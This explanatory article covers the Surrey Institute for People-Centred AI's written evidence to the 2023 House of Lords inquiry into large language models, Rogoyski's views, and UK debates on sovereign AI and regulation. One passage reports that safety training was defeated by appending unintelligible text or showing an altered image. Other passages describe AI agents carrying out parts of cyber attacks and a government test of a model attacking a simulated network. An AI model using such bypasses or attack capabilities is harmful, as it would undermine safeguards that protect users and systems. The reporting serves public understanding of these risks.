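# Andrew Rogoyski, the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI and the 2023 Lords inquiry into large language models

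## The inquiry and who gave evidence to it

Andrew Rogoyski directs partnerships and innovation at the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI, part of the University of Surrey in Guildford, England. In 2023 the institute sent written evidence to a parliamentary inquiry into large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on large amounts of text to predict sequences and can therefore write, summarise, translate and code. The Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, ran the inquiry and published its findings in February 2024 as *Large language models and generative AI*.

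The committee numbered the institute's submission LLM0060. The committee lists the institute as the sender and does not name Rogoyski, who is connected with the submission through his job at the institute. Nobody from the institute spoke at a hearing.

### What the committee can do

The Lords appoint the Communications and Digital Committee in each session of Parliament to consider the media, digital and creative industries and to "highlight areas of concern to Parliament and the public". When it reported on LLMs, it had thirteen members and its chair was Baroness Stowell of Beeston, a Conservative peer. Such a committee chooses a subject, calls for written evidence, questions witnesses in public, writes to ministers and regulators, and publishes conclusions and recommendations. It cannot change the law, and ministers do not have to follow its recommendations, but by convention the Government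 replies in writing.

During the inquiry, the committee asked whether the Government was expanding its defences against cyber attacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse material and disinformation made with AI. The Government declined to say, and the committee could do little more than record the refusal and list the work that ministers confirmed.

The Government responded to the report on 2 May 2024, and Stowell wrote back the same day to Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to Wiggin's *Generative AI and LLMs*, a law firm's summary of the letter, Stowell called the Government's record on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating". Donelan replied on 16 May. The process ended with a debate in the Lords chamber on 21 November 2024, after a general election had brought in a different government. The motion, as given in the official record, Hansard's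 *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), was that the House "takes note" of the report. A motion in that form lets peers debate a subject without committing the House or the Government to anything.

### From the call for evidence to the report

The inquiry opened on 7 July 2023, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models*, the official list of its documents. SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee launches inquiry into large language models* (2023), a notice for technology lawyers published three days later, gives the inquiry's purpose as working out what the UK needed to do over the next one to three years. The call for written evidence ran from July to September, according to the trade body techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*.

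Much of the call concerned the AI White Paper, the policy paper of March 2023 in which the Government chose to rely on existing regulators, using their existing powers, instead of creating a regulator for AI. The committee asked six questions, most of them with follow-ups:

1. How will LLMs develop over the next three years, and how could anyone become more confident in such forecasts?
2. What are the greatest opportunities and risks in that period, and how should one think about risk?
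3. Does the White Paper deal adequately with LLMs, or do they need an approach of their own? What happens if open-source models multiply?
4. Do the UK's regulators have the expertise and resources to respond, and if not, what would help?
5. What options exist, regulatory or otherwise, for handling the risks and gaining the benefits? How would they work in practice, when in an AI system's life would they work best, and how could government avoid unintended consequences?
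6. How does the UK's approach compare with those of the EU, the US and China, and how likely are the rules to diverge?

None of the six questions is about copyright or a sovereign LLM capability, which roughly means a state's ability to build or run a language model under its own control. The committee nevertheless gave copyright a whole chapter and sovereign capability twelve paragraphs. A body that answered only the questions could have left both topics out, so the absence of its name from those pages is weak evidence of its views on them.

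Hearings began on 12 September 2023. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) lists nine members present and four witnesses: Ian Hogarth, who chaired the Government's Frontier AI Taskforce; Jean Innes, chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute; Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge; and Ben Brooks of Stability AI. Two days later Stowell wrote to ten regulators, from the communications regulator Ofcom to the exams regulator Ofqual, to find out how ready they were. Most of their replies are dated October. In December members visited the software firm Intuit, then Google and University College London. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, served as specialist adviser.

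The committee took evidence from 41 expert witnesses, who answered 145 numbered questions. It also reviewed over 900 pages of written evidence, in submissions numbered up to LLM0120. It published its report on 2 February 2024, less than seven months after launching the inquiry.

### Rogoyski's post and experience

Rogoyski was innovation and partnership director of Surrey's AI institute before the inquiry opened. The interviewer introduced him by that title in Archives of IT's *Andrew Rogoyski Full Interview Transcript* (2023), recorded in April of that year. He had come to the university in a broader role. Surrey Research Park's undated interview *forging links between business and academia* describes him as newly arrived and heading industry partnerships in AI, 5G and 6G, and cyber security.

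Rogoyski's post at the institute is managerial. According to *People*, the University of Surrey's staff page for the institute, he builds relationships with outside organisations and looks after knowledge exchange, intellectual property and business incubation. Professor Adrian Hilton is the institute's founding director and also directs the university's centre for vision, speech and signal processing.

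Rogoyski gives the fullest account of his career in his University of Surrey profile, *Andrew Rogoyski*. He took a doctorate in laser-generated plasmas and worked at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory, then joined Logica, an IT company, where he led a signal and image processing group that worked on early AI systems. He later ran the space division of QinetiQ, a defence technology company. He then advised government on innovation and cyber security as a consultant. While on secondment to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of UK government, he wrote the UK's first cyber export strategy and contributed to new export controls. Before Surrey, he was a vice president in the UK cyber business of CGI, an IT services firm, and innovation director at Roke Manor Research. He also advises a techUK board and NatWest Group's technology advisory board.

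Rogoyski has written government strategy and sold technology to government, so he is well placed to judge whether regulators can cope, or why specialists leave the public sector. His profile shows less experience relevant to how LLMs would develop. It lists papers from the 1990s on sonar and target recognition and a later report on AI adoption in Thailand, but none of these is about building language models.

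### Who wrote LLM0060

Appendix 2 of the report shows how each witness gave evidence. Two asterisks beside a name mean oral and written evidence, one means oral only, and none means written only. The entry for the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI has no asterisk, so its evidence was written only.

The asterisks are not perfectly reliable. Hayleigh Bosher, a copyright scholar at Brunel, has two in one part of the appendix and one in another. The committee also lists its oral witnesses by hearing, so the asterisks can be checked. That list contains 41 people, and neither Rogoyski nor anyone else from the Surrey institute is among them.

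Writing without appearing was no mark of low standing. OpenAI, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Oxford Internet Institute all did the same.

A search of Parliament's website did not find the text of LLM0060, so its date, length, structure and any named authors are unknown. It probably arrived while the call for evidence was open, but that is a guess based on its number, which falls in the middle of the series.

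Rogoyski's absence from Appendix 2 does not rule him out as an author. The appendix lists the Oxford Internet Institute's submission under the institute's name alone, but *Oxford Internet Institute, University of Oxford—written evidence (LLM0074)*, by Bean, Kirk and colleagues, carries the names of six researchers. The Surrey document could also carry individual names. A director of partnerships would be a natural person to draft or sign it, but so would others at the institute. Its current staff page includes a lecturer in AI and regulation, a specialist in AI and the future of work, and a senior lecturer who leads research on foundation models, the wider class to which LLMs belong. The available record identifies LLM0060 as the institute's evidence but does not show whether Rogoyski contributed to it.

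LLM0060 could be confused with LLM0028, a separate submission from AGENCY, a research team funded by UK Research and Innovation. AGENCY's members include academics from Surrey, Newcastle, Durham, Birmingham and two London universities. The committee cites LLM0028 in notes 277 and 280, on the EU's AI Act and on lessons from abroad.

### Where the committee cites the Surrey evidence

The eight chapters of the report have 431 footnotes, of which four cite LLM0060:

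- **Paragraph 63, note 101 (jobs).** The committee found no plausible evidence that AI was about to cause widespread unemployment. The note also cites the Market Research Society, the Creators' Rights Alliance and a study by the bank Goldman Sachs.
- **Paragraph 71, note 110 (the White Paper).** Businesses broadly welcomed the Government's framework, the committee wrote, while others criticised it for expecting too much of regulators and for putting off decisions on regulation. The Surrey institute is one of three critics in the note, with the National Union of Journalists and the Glenlead Centre.
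- **Paragraph 76, note 128 (expertise).** The Government will struggle to strengthen the public sector with AI specialists if the best of them take more attractive offers overseas. The note also cites oral answers from Jeremy Silver, chief executive of the accelerator Digital Catapult, and Dame Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser.
- **Paragraph 122, note 206 (misinformation).** LLMs tend to "hallucinate", producing plausible but false answers, and so can misinform users without anyone intending it. Here the Surrey evidence is the only source.

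Three of the four are in the chapter on government strategy and one is in the chapter on risk. None is in the passage on sovereign capability. The committee never names the institute in the body of the text, but refers in five paragraphs to the Royal Academy of Engineering, which also gave only written evidence.

Some of the committee's notes give the wrong number, so a search by number alone might miss something. Note 417, for instance, lists Publishers' Licensing Services under AGENCY's number, and note 152 lists a professor at University College London under the Copyright Clearance Center's. A search for "Surrey" finds the same four notes and the entry in Appendix 2.

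### Citation and agreement

A committee may cite a submission in its report, make the same point using other people's evidence, or reach the opposite conclusion. Only a citation shows that the committee used the submission.

A citation does not show that the committee agreed with the evidence cited. Note 110 is the clearest case, because paragraph 71 describes what critics thought of the White Paper. The committee gives its own view in paragraph 195, where it writes, "We support the overall White Paper approach." It then complains about slow delivery and thinly resourced regulators, so it did not simply overrule the critics. At note 206, by contrast, the committee makes the statement about hallucination as its own and cites nobody else for it.

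A footnote shows that the committee thought a submission supported a sentence, but it does not reproduce what the witness wrote. When four sources share a footnote, as they do on unemployment, each may have supported a different part of the claim, or a weaker version of it.

Agreement without citation is even weaker evidence of influence. By the autumn of 2023 dozens of organisations were telling the committee similar things about skills, regulators and disinformation, so a view it shared with the Surrey institute could have reached it by many routes. LLM0060 may have influenced members without being cited, since they had all the written evidence, but the published record would not show it. The same caution applies to Rogoyski's interviews and press comments, which are evidence of his opinions on the day he gave them and not a substitute for the text that the institute sent to the Lords.

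## What language models could do and what risks they carried

In the first two questions of its call for evidence, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked how LLMs would develop over three years and what opportunities and risks they would bring. On these subjects, the committee cites the institute's evidence (LLM0060) only on hallucination and unemployment, so its footnotes don't show what the institute forecast about the size, cost or spread of models.

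Rogoyski also commented publicly on several of these matters outside the inquiry, giving his own views rather than the institute's evidence. He wrote an article on AI and jobs in March 2023, four months before the inquiry opened. In November 2023 he commented on the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI safety that governments agreed at a summit in England. He also discussed deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of real people, ahead of the 2024 elections.

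### How models would develop

The committee expected models to become bigger, more capable and much more expensive. The computing power used in training had grown by a factor of 55 million in a decade. Ian Hogarth of the Frontier AI Taskforce told members that next-generation models might use up to a million times more within ten years. The research group Epoch estimated that developing a leading model could cost between $600 million and $3 billion over the next three years.

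The committee also expected smaller models to do useful work cheaply, some of them on a phone. It expected open access models, whose code, parameters or training details are largely available to others, to multiply. It thought these models were unlikely to beat the best closed models within three years across a full set of benchmarks, but would be good enough for many users.

Rogoyski's comment in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration* also relied on Hogarth, who had described at the summit how much AI's power might grow in 2024. Rogoyski gave no figures of his own, but concluded that governments would have to control AI's development at a pace unfamiliar to many policymakers. He called the new UK and US safety institutes sensible, but feared that AI would have moved on by the time they knew how to operate. The committee reached a similar view of the pace of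 change after also hearing from Hogarth, so the two views are not independent.

In question 1a of its call for evidence, the committee acknowledged "the inherent uncertainty of forecasts in this area" and asked how to reduce it. Nyamande (2023) reproduces the question in *Capabilities and Trends of Large Language Models*, the response from the IT professional body BCS. In *RSS Evidence for Communications and Digital Lords Select Committee Inquiry* (2023), the Royal Statistical Society proposed that the Government fund a Centre for AI Evaluation, arguing that better testing of models would give a better idea of how they would develop.

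In its report, the committee said the difficulty arose because extra computing power and data do not improve a model's problem-solving predictably. It could give figures for what developers would spend, but was therefore much vaguer about what that spending would achieve. It saw a "realistic possibility" of unexpected leaps in ability, and thought AI might automate some of the work of building AI.

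### The opportunities

The committee compared the likely impact of LLMs to that of the internet. It pointed to tasks the models could already do, such as translating, writing code, drafting office documents and finding patterns across large numbers of research papers. Entirely new products were still rare, though people were speculating about a personal assistant that could act across many services.

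In March 2023, Rogoyski's *Why we shouldn’t worry about AI taking our jobs (yet)* gave a more modest example of the benefits, in which writers save time by getting a first draft from ChatGPT and editing it.

By November Rogoyski was more interested in how benefits depend on safety. He endorsed a remark by Věra Jourová, who represented the EU at the summit, that the debate should cover risk and benefit together. He told the Science Media Centre that governments would need technical and legal controls "in order to reap the rewards". The committee also wanted action on risk, but it complained that the Government had become so absorbed in high-stakes safety that it was neglecting commercial opportunity.

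### Invented answers

An LLM produces a likely continuation of the text it receives, but nothing in that process guarantees that the continuation is true. The committee gives this as part of the reason that models hallucinate. It cites the Surrey evidence for a sentence about unintended misinformation. That sentence is easy to overlook because its paragraph is mostly about deliberate disinformation.

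Rogoyski had made a related point in March 2023, when he wrote of "quite plausible nonsense" and gave the example of Galactica, a model that Meta withdrew in less than a week. He saw the problem as how believable the output was, and he recommended a human editor, at least for media companies that publish AI-written text. Someone asking a chatbot a question at home has no editor, and even an editor helps only if they can spot the mistakes, which is hardest when the mistakes are believable.

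According to the committee, language models hallucinated, showed bias, repeated private data from their training, struggled with multi-step tasks and reached answers in ways that nobody could fully trace. The committee could not say how soon anyone should use them in high-stakes settings such as critical national infrastructure, but it thought some improvement within three years was "highly likely", including in memory, error correction and complex tasks.

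According to UK Parliament's transcript of the hearing on 19 September 2023, Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the LLM company Cohere, said that any use affecting a real outcome in someone's life, as in law or medicine, should be heavily regulated. He also thought people misjudge LLMs because the models converse like humans and so seem to reason like them.

### Deliberate misuse

The committee concluded that the nearest security risk was existing crime and hostile activity becoming easier and cheaper. To describe how bad things could get, it borrowed a scale from the Government's National Risk Register:

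| Measure | Minor | Limited | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths | 1–8 | 9–40 | 41–200 | 201–1,000 | Over 1,000 |
| Casualties | 1–17 | 18–80 | 81–400 | 400–2,000 | Over 2,000 |
| Economic damage, in pounds | Millions | Tens of millions | Hundreds of millions | Billions | Tens of billions |

The Lords inquiry's report rated the likely security harms of the next three years between minor and moderate. It grouped them into cyber attacks, terrorism, synthetic child sexual abuse material and disinformation, and described a reasonable worst case for each. For disinformation, this was interference that left a country in long-term disagreement about whether an election result was valid.

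Two witnesses on 19 September differed widely on the scale of the risk, according to UK Parliament's transcript. Chris Anley of the cyber security company NCC Group saw "little to no direct evidence" of AI in the incidents his company handled, and he judged the added risk to be small to moderate.

Lyric Jain, who runs the counter-disinformation company Logically, was more alarmed. The Internet Research Agency spent $10 million to $20 million on its campaign around the 2016 US election, and Jain said a comparable one would now cost about $1,000. His company also tried a sample of disinformation prompts on models with safeguards, and the safeguards failed to block 85% of them. Jain sells protection against this threat, but the 85% figure comes from a test, and Anley's evidence concerned a different kind of attack.

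Rogoyski worried more about misuse than about job losses. He wrote in March 2023 that trolls and scammers were already cloning voices and that ChatGPT could write malware. For the malware claim, he linked to an article by the security company Check Point that the committee later cited in its section on cyber risk. They agreed on this point because they had read the same article. LLM0060 does not appear in the committee's notes on cyber attacks.

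Rogoyski said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to survey of tech experts on concerns of AI deepfakes* that it was "almost inevitable" that deepfakes would appear in many of the elections due in 2024. He also warned of damage to already fragile trust in institutions. The committee was also worried about elections, citing the National Cyber Security Centre and several witnesses.

### Jobs, bias and concentrated power

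In his March 2023 article, Rogoyski asked whether AI would displace human work and answered, "Probably not, at least in the short term", because machine-written text needed human supervision and people adapt to new tools. He made an exception for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with human-level ability at most kinds of task, after which "all bets are off". The committee, citing LLM0060 among others, also saw no sign of imminent mass unemployment.

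In November, Rogoyski noted with interest that delegates at Bletchley were coming to agree that AI should not further concentrate power and wealth. The committee shared this concern, calling the risk "real and growing", but it drew on other witnesses. It also spent several paragraphs on bias in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and medical diagnosis. Rogoyski did not discuss bias in the March article or the November comment.

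### Catastrophe and loss of control

The committee described three routes to catastrophe. A model might help someone make and release a biological or chemical agent. AI agents might carry out sophisticated cyber attacks semi-autonomously while improving themselves. Or a model built into the systems that run water, gas or electricity might suddenly fail in a way that engineers could not trace.

The committee defined catastrophe inconsistently. Its summary requires more than 1,000 UK deaths and tens of billions in financial damage, but paragraph 130 joins the two with "and/or", so a purely financial disaster would also count.

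The committee judged catastrophic events unlikely within three years but did not rule them out. Dame Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, had told members that there were no agreed warning signs for the more catastrophic risks, which the committee called an "intelligence blind spot". Its estimate therefore rested mostly on what witnesses thought plausible.

The committee used "existential risk" to mean a global threat to human life. It thought it "almost certain" that no such threat would materialise within three years and highly likely that none would within a decade. In the executive summary, it called wider concerns about existential risk "exaggerated". It was more careful in chapter 5, where it accepted a remote chance of such a threat and acknowledged that some experts were worried about the longer term.

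Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the committee its most developed argument for concern. According to UK Parliament's transcript, however, he largely accepted Blunsom's view that the LLMs of 2023 posed no strong existential risk. He called them "a piece of the puzzle" and thought the biggest missing piece was long-term planning in the real world.

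Russell used AlphaGo, an AI system that plans 60 to 80 moves ahead in the board game Go, to explain the gap between AI and human planning. For a robot that sends a command to its motors every millisecond, planning that many steps ahead would cover less than a tenth of a second. People plan further ahead by first deciding on something large, such as attending a meeting, and working out the smaller actions later. He thought an AI that could do this would be far more useful, and far more dangerous if its goals were harmful.

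Some of Russell's colleagues thought there might be as little as five years to work out what to do. Russell was more cautious, but could not say with any certainty that it would take more than 20. The committee quoted his remark about 20 years but omitted the five-year estimate. The committee's own confidence about the coming decade fits better with Blunsom's evidence, and with surveys it cited in which some respondents put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at 10%.

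Russell also warned that AI systems, which talk to hundreds of millions of people, could slowly make countries more hostile to one another until they went to war without knowing why. This danger doesn't require an AI that can plan, which matters because much of the reassurance the committee heard was based on what LLMs could not yet do. The committee left the example out of its section on existential risk.

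The committee was more receptive to Rogoyski's evidence on safety training. He said developers train a model to refuse dangerous questions by telling it "bad dog" whenever it answers one. Groups including his own had defeated this training by adding an unintelligible string of text to the question, or by showing the model an invisibly altered picture of the Eiffel Tower. The committee repeated his point about the added text and asked the AI Safety Institute to find ways to encourage systems that are safe by design.

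Rogoyski did not estimate the probability of catastrophe in his March or November comments. His phrase "all bets are off" could mean mass unemployment or something much worse, so it is weak evidence of whether he agreed with the committee about existential risk.

### The forecasts three years later

Witnesses had to submit their evidence by 5 September 2023, according to UK Parliament. A three-year period counted from that deadline ended in September 2026, while one counted from the committee's report will end in February 2027.

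The warning the committee took from the Surrey evidence has held up well. In 2026 the Open Data Institute, which had also given evidence to the inquiry, tested popular LLMs with more than 22,000 prompts that a member of the public might type, such as how to apply for universal credit. It found that the models could not provide reliable information on health, taxes and benefits, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. The test showed that ordinary questions, asked with no intent to deceive, still produced unreliable answers, though it did not measure how many people acted on them.

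The committee was also right that attacks would become easier, but it probably underestimated how much would change. In a parliamentary debate on 10 December 2025, recorded by Westminster Brief, a speaker described an intrusion in which AI did at least part of the work autonomously. The speaker also cited a warning from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that the barriers to sophisticated attacks had fallen dramatically and that less experienced groups could now carry them out.

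Breaking into a computer system takes many steps, so the case also supports the committee's forecast that models would improve at complex tasks. It fits less well with the committee's view that near-term risks would not be qualitatively new. An AI that carries out part of an attack itself resembles the semi-autonomous agents that the committee discussed under catastrophic risk and said did not yet exist. The debate record contains no account of catastrophic harm, so the committee's estimate of the damage may still be right. Russell had proposed that regulators recall any AI system that broke into another computer, an example that now looks realistic.

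Rogoyski's forecast about jobs is too vague to assess, because he never said how long the short term was. By September 2025 his emphasis had changed. *AI's growing impact on jobs and the coming talent void* (Rogoyski, 2025), a comment on a Microsoft study, describes knowledge workers as among those most at risk and people in physical jobs, such as nurses and mechanics, as the safest. He could hold both views, because workers at risk may not lose their jobs. His forecast about deepfakes was more definite but easy to fulfil, since a few fakes in each country would have been enough. He set no measure for his more important claim, which was about trust.

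Nobody has linked an LLM to a catastrophe that killed more than 1,000 people in the UK. The committee expected this, but three years without such a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk was low, because that would still have been the most likely result if the chance had been one in ten. The ten-year forecast about existential risk runs until 2034. Russell's remark about 20 years is even harder to test, because he said only what he could not rule out.

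## A British sovereign model and the regulation of AI

The committee cites the institute's evidence (LLM0060) on two policy matters, the weaknesses of the AI White Paper and the overseas jobs that tempt AI specialists away. It cites nothing from the institute on a sovereign LLM, so its report does not show what the institute meant by the term or whether it wanted one.

Three years later, Rogoyski published his own views on sovereignty in a paper with Alan Woodward, a Surrey professor who specialises in cyber security. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) examines what a country can do when another government can cut off its access to the best AI models. The paper is separate from the inquiry and mostly concerns events of 2025 and 2026, so it does not show what the institute wrote in 2023.

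### What "sovereign" can mean

A country that wants a sovereign model can train one from scratch, pay a developer to build one to its specification, or run an existing model on computers it controls. People call all three "sovereign", although the costs are very different.

The first public calls were for a national model that would help British industry. In February 2023, according to Lewis Silkin's *Could UK build a national large language AI model* (2023), a senior BT executive told MPs that the UK urgently needed its own LLM so that its companies could compete with American and Chinese rivals.

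The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee was more interested in a model for government departments and public services, and it compared three ways of getting one. Buying a commercial product would be quick and cheap, but the Government would depend on the supplier and have little oversight of the product's safeguards, biases and handling of data. Building a model from scratch would give the Government more control, but would need expensive, high-risk research that it may be poorly suited to do. The committee preferred to commission a developer, who would train a model to the Government's safety and ethical standards, then license the Government to run it on its own secure infrastructure. It recommended only that ministers explore whether this was feasible.

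Woodward and Rogoyski mainly emphasise running existing models, which they call "inference sovereignty". Inference means using a trained model to produce answers. A government would store a copy of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and keep enough computing power in its own country to run it for sensitive work.

The committee did not assess that option separately. Once the Government holds the file, nobody can withdraw it, which mostly resolves the committee's worry about depending on a supplier. The worry about bias remains because someone else still chose the training data.

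Organisations can also take an open model and train it further. In Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach*, Jonathan Richard Schwarz of Thomson Reuters says that spending a billion dollars to train a model from scratch "might just produce something that is competitive". His company instead built on an open model, using its own data and expertise in fields such as law. The resulting model was strong on specialist work and still performed well on general tasks.

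### The case for a national capability

Several witnesses wanted a public model for reasons unrelated to foreign control. Dame Muffy Calder, a former Chief Scientific Adviser for Scotland, told the committee that the UK had "fabulous resources" in health, geospatial, environmental and statistical data. Each department could adapt a smaller model to its own work. The Open Data Institute thought a sovereign capability could support research and innovation more widely. The AI Council, which advised ministers until 2023, had proposed a "proving ground" where researchers and practitioners would solve the practical problems of using AI for national priorities.

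Sir Tony Blair and Lord Hague argued in a joint report in February 2023, before the inquiry opened, that a domestic capability would reduce reliance on outside suppliers for a critical technology. The committee cites them for this argument, so it was already public whether or not the institute also made it.

The risk of depending on a foreign supplier became concrete on 12 June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that legal commentators saw this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running AI model. The order came three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the defence think tank RUSI. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models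 off for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that such a loss would hurt a country's cyber defenders more than its attackers. Hostile groups can misuse ordinary commercial accounts or strip the safeguards from open models, while a bank or water company that obeys the law loses its tools. They admit that they are generalising from one episode of less than three weeks. They expect more such episodes because governments tend to reuse a power once they have demonstrated it, and because the US had also set up a standing process for reviewing models before release.

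A British model running on computers in Britain could still be exposed to an order from the US government if an American company runs those computers. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* reports that foreign cloud providers own and operate the overwhelming majority of the computing infrastructure on UK soil.

### Cost, obsolescence and good enough alternatives

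Epoch told the committee that building and maintaining the infrastructure for an LLM cost $300 million to $600 million. Renting enough computing power to train one might cost $40 million to $100 million. The committee thought such costs might fall.

Frontier models, by contrast, became more expensive to train. Using Epoch's later estimates, Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of a final training run has grown 3.5 times a year since 2020, and they expect single runs to pass $1 billion by 2027. Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer in Bristol, draws about 5 megawatts, while one frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no country outside the US and China is credibly on course to build frontier models independently.

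Matching an older model, by contrast, quickly gets cheaper. Better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so after two years the same result takes about an eighth as much. A determined government can therefore always afford to match last year's model. But any expensive new model it builds will soon be ordinary, which is a good reason not to spend the whole budget on one.

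Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a set of smaller purchases:

| What a country pays for | Rough cost | Problem it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domestic computers running open or licensed models for sensitive work | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing access to a foreign model |
| National control of data, with legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal and institutional | Foreign access to sensitive data |
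| Open models adapted to national languages and priority subjects | Under $10 million per model | Needs that the market neglects |
| Independent testing and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use AI |

The plan depends on open models being good enough. The paper's main test case is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. British and American government testers had it attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack took 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. Defenders who had to fall back on Kimi K3 would have a capable general model, but one well behind the leading models on cyber tasks.

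Moonshot also recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run Kimi K3, so running the model is harder than downloading it. The US was also reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models. If US allies had to adopt the same restrictions, the US government would control both the UK's main supply and its backup. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves and regularly test that they can switch to them.

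Their most effective argument against a grand national model is that, for a country with limited money, a pound spent on the basic security of critical infrastructure almost certainly buys more protection today than one spent on training models. Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), the press release for the paper, calls a frontier AI model "made in the UK" an "impossible task".

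### What the UK has paid for

In April 2023, before the Lords asked for a sovereign capability, the Government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, partly to "ensure sovereign capabilities". By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, and officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had taken over the work on strengthening UK capabilities. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, told the committee on 17 October 2023 that the Government had "pivoted" into a "tunnel of safety and security risks".

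Viscount Camrose, then Minister for AI and Intellectual Property, told the committee he could see the advantages of a sovereign LLM "in principle". He wanted to "wait for the evidence", and expected further advice in early 2024 on the next generation of models. The ministers responsible for the Government's formal response lost office at the general election two months after it.

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the new Labour government committed £2 billion to expand public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, and capacity rose from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS within a year of its January 2025 plan. (An exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second.) In April 2026 a Sovereign AI Unit began a £500 million programme to invest in British firms. That month Liz Kendall, the Technology Secretary, cited the unit in a speech on AI and national security as an example of government working in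 new ways (DSIT, *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, 2026).

One of the firms the programme chose is Cosine, founded in London in 2023. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* describes Cosine's Lumen Sovereign as a frontier coding model due in late 2026. By June, BT, BAE Systems, Lloyds, NatWest and others had signed memoranda to help design the model, so it was not yet finished, although the headline of FinTech Global's *Cosine builds UK's first sovereign frontier AI model* (2026) suggests it was. These memoranda are much weaker evidence of demand than purchases would be.

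Cosine is not the only company that claims to be first. In November 2025, according to Raconteur's *Locai Labs and Civo sign deal*, Locai Labs launched what it called the UK's first foundational LLM. It then agreed with the cloud company Civo to develop the UK's "first" sovereign models. Both claims can be true only if "sovereign" means more than British.

*UK unveils Sovereign AI collaboration designed for its languages and public services* describes a more modest project, a model for reasoning in English and Welsh. About 850,000 people in Wales speak Welsh, and large American companies have less reason to serve them. University College London leads the work with Bangor University and the American chip company NVIDIA. The project fits the third row of the table above well, though NVIDIA's role shows how little of the supply chain is British.

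This spending is close to what Woodward and Rogoyski recommend, as they say themselves. They describe the UK as buying domestic capacity, testing, national models and talent without claiming parity with the frontier. The spending is also similar to the committee's preferred approach of working through outside developers. The UK cannot buy guaranteed access to American models, and Woodward and Rogoyski think it will have to negotiate that with the US government.

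### Regulators and the White Paper

The White Paper gave existing regulators five principles to apply, including safety, fairness and transparency, but put none of them into law. The UK has about 90 regulators, so the Government also promised central teams to coordinate them and watch for gaps. The committee counted the Surrey institute among the critics who thought the Government was asking too much of regulators.

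The committee's survey of ten regulators supports that criticism. Ofcom had 60 data scientists and machine learning experts. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which would have to deal with discriminatory AI, had no data scientists or AI governance specialists. The medicines regulator had one and a half governance specialists and two data scientists. In November 2023, eight months after the White Paper, regulators told the committee that they still did not know what form the central teams would take.

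Other witnesses had already made the same point as the Surrey institute in person, before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 17 October 2023. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute thought the central teams were needed to stop difficult issues falling between regulators. The Ada Lovelace Institute, represented by Michael Birtwistle, and techUK, represented by Katherine Holden, both wanted the teams well resourced.

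The same is true of its warning about specialists going overseas. Dame Angela McLean wanted better pay for technical public servants and more secondments. Hall feared that the UK was slipping down international league tables for skills. David Barber of University College London called a fall in funded AI doctoral places "alarming".

Rogoyski still held a similar view in 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend incentives to keep qualified people at home and describe a "brain drain" towards countries with the best AI infrastructure. They also report that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the US has fallen by 89% since 2017. These claims are hard to reconcile unless people are going somewhere other than the US, and their paper gives no other destination.

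### Regulatory capture and open models

A regulator without its own experts has to rely on outside ones, usually from the companies it regulates. The committee thought that this reliance and lobbying could each lead to regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve a few firms. Neil Lawrence of Cambridge warned of "a very serious danger" of capture. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also warned of it, fearing a "government-protected cartel" of large AI companies, although as an investor in their competitors it would have its own interest in saying so.

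The committee considered the appointment of Ian Hogarth, who had invested in AI companies before the Government chose him to lead its taskforce. It found no suggestion that his investments had influenced policy. DSIT had required him to sell some of them, but there was no deadline for confirming publicly that he had done so. The committee asked for such confirmation within six months of any similar appointment. It also wanted officials to have their ideas challenged systematically and to measure how new rules affect competition.

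Regulatory capture seemed most likely with open access models, because companies with closed models could gain from rules that burden open ones. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which releases open models, said that weak competition policy had already produced "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers". Google DeepMind replied that once a model is public, anyone can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it. Camrose said he would strongly favour open models if they could be frozen at their current ability, but he worried about the next generation.

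The committee refused to back either side. It wanted ministers to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy, and thought a ban on open models would be disproportionate and probably ineffective. By 2026, Rogoyski saw open models as a matter of national security because they provide a backup that no foreign company can switch off. He and Woodward accept DeepMind's point about safeguards but think the backup is worth that drawback.

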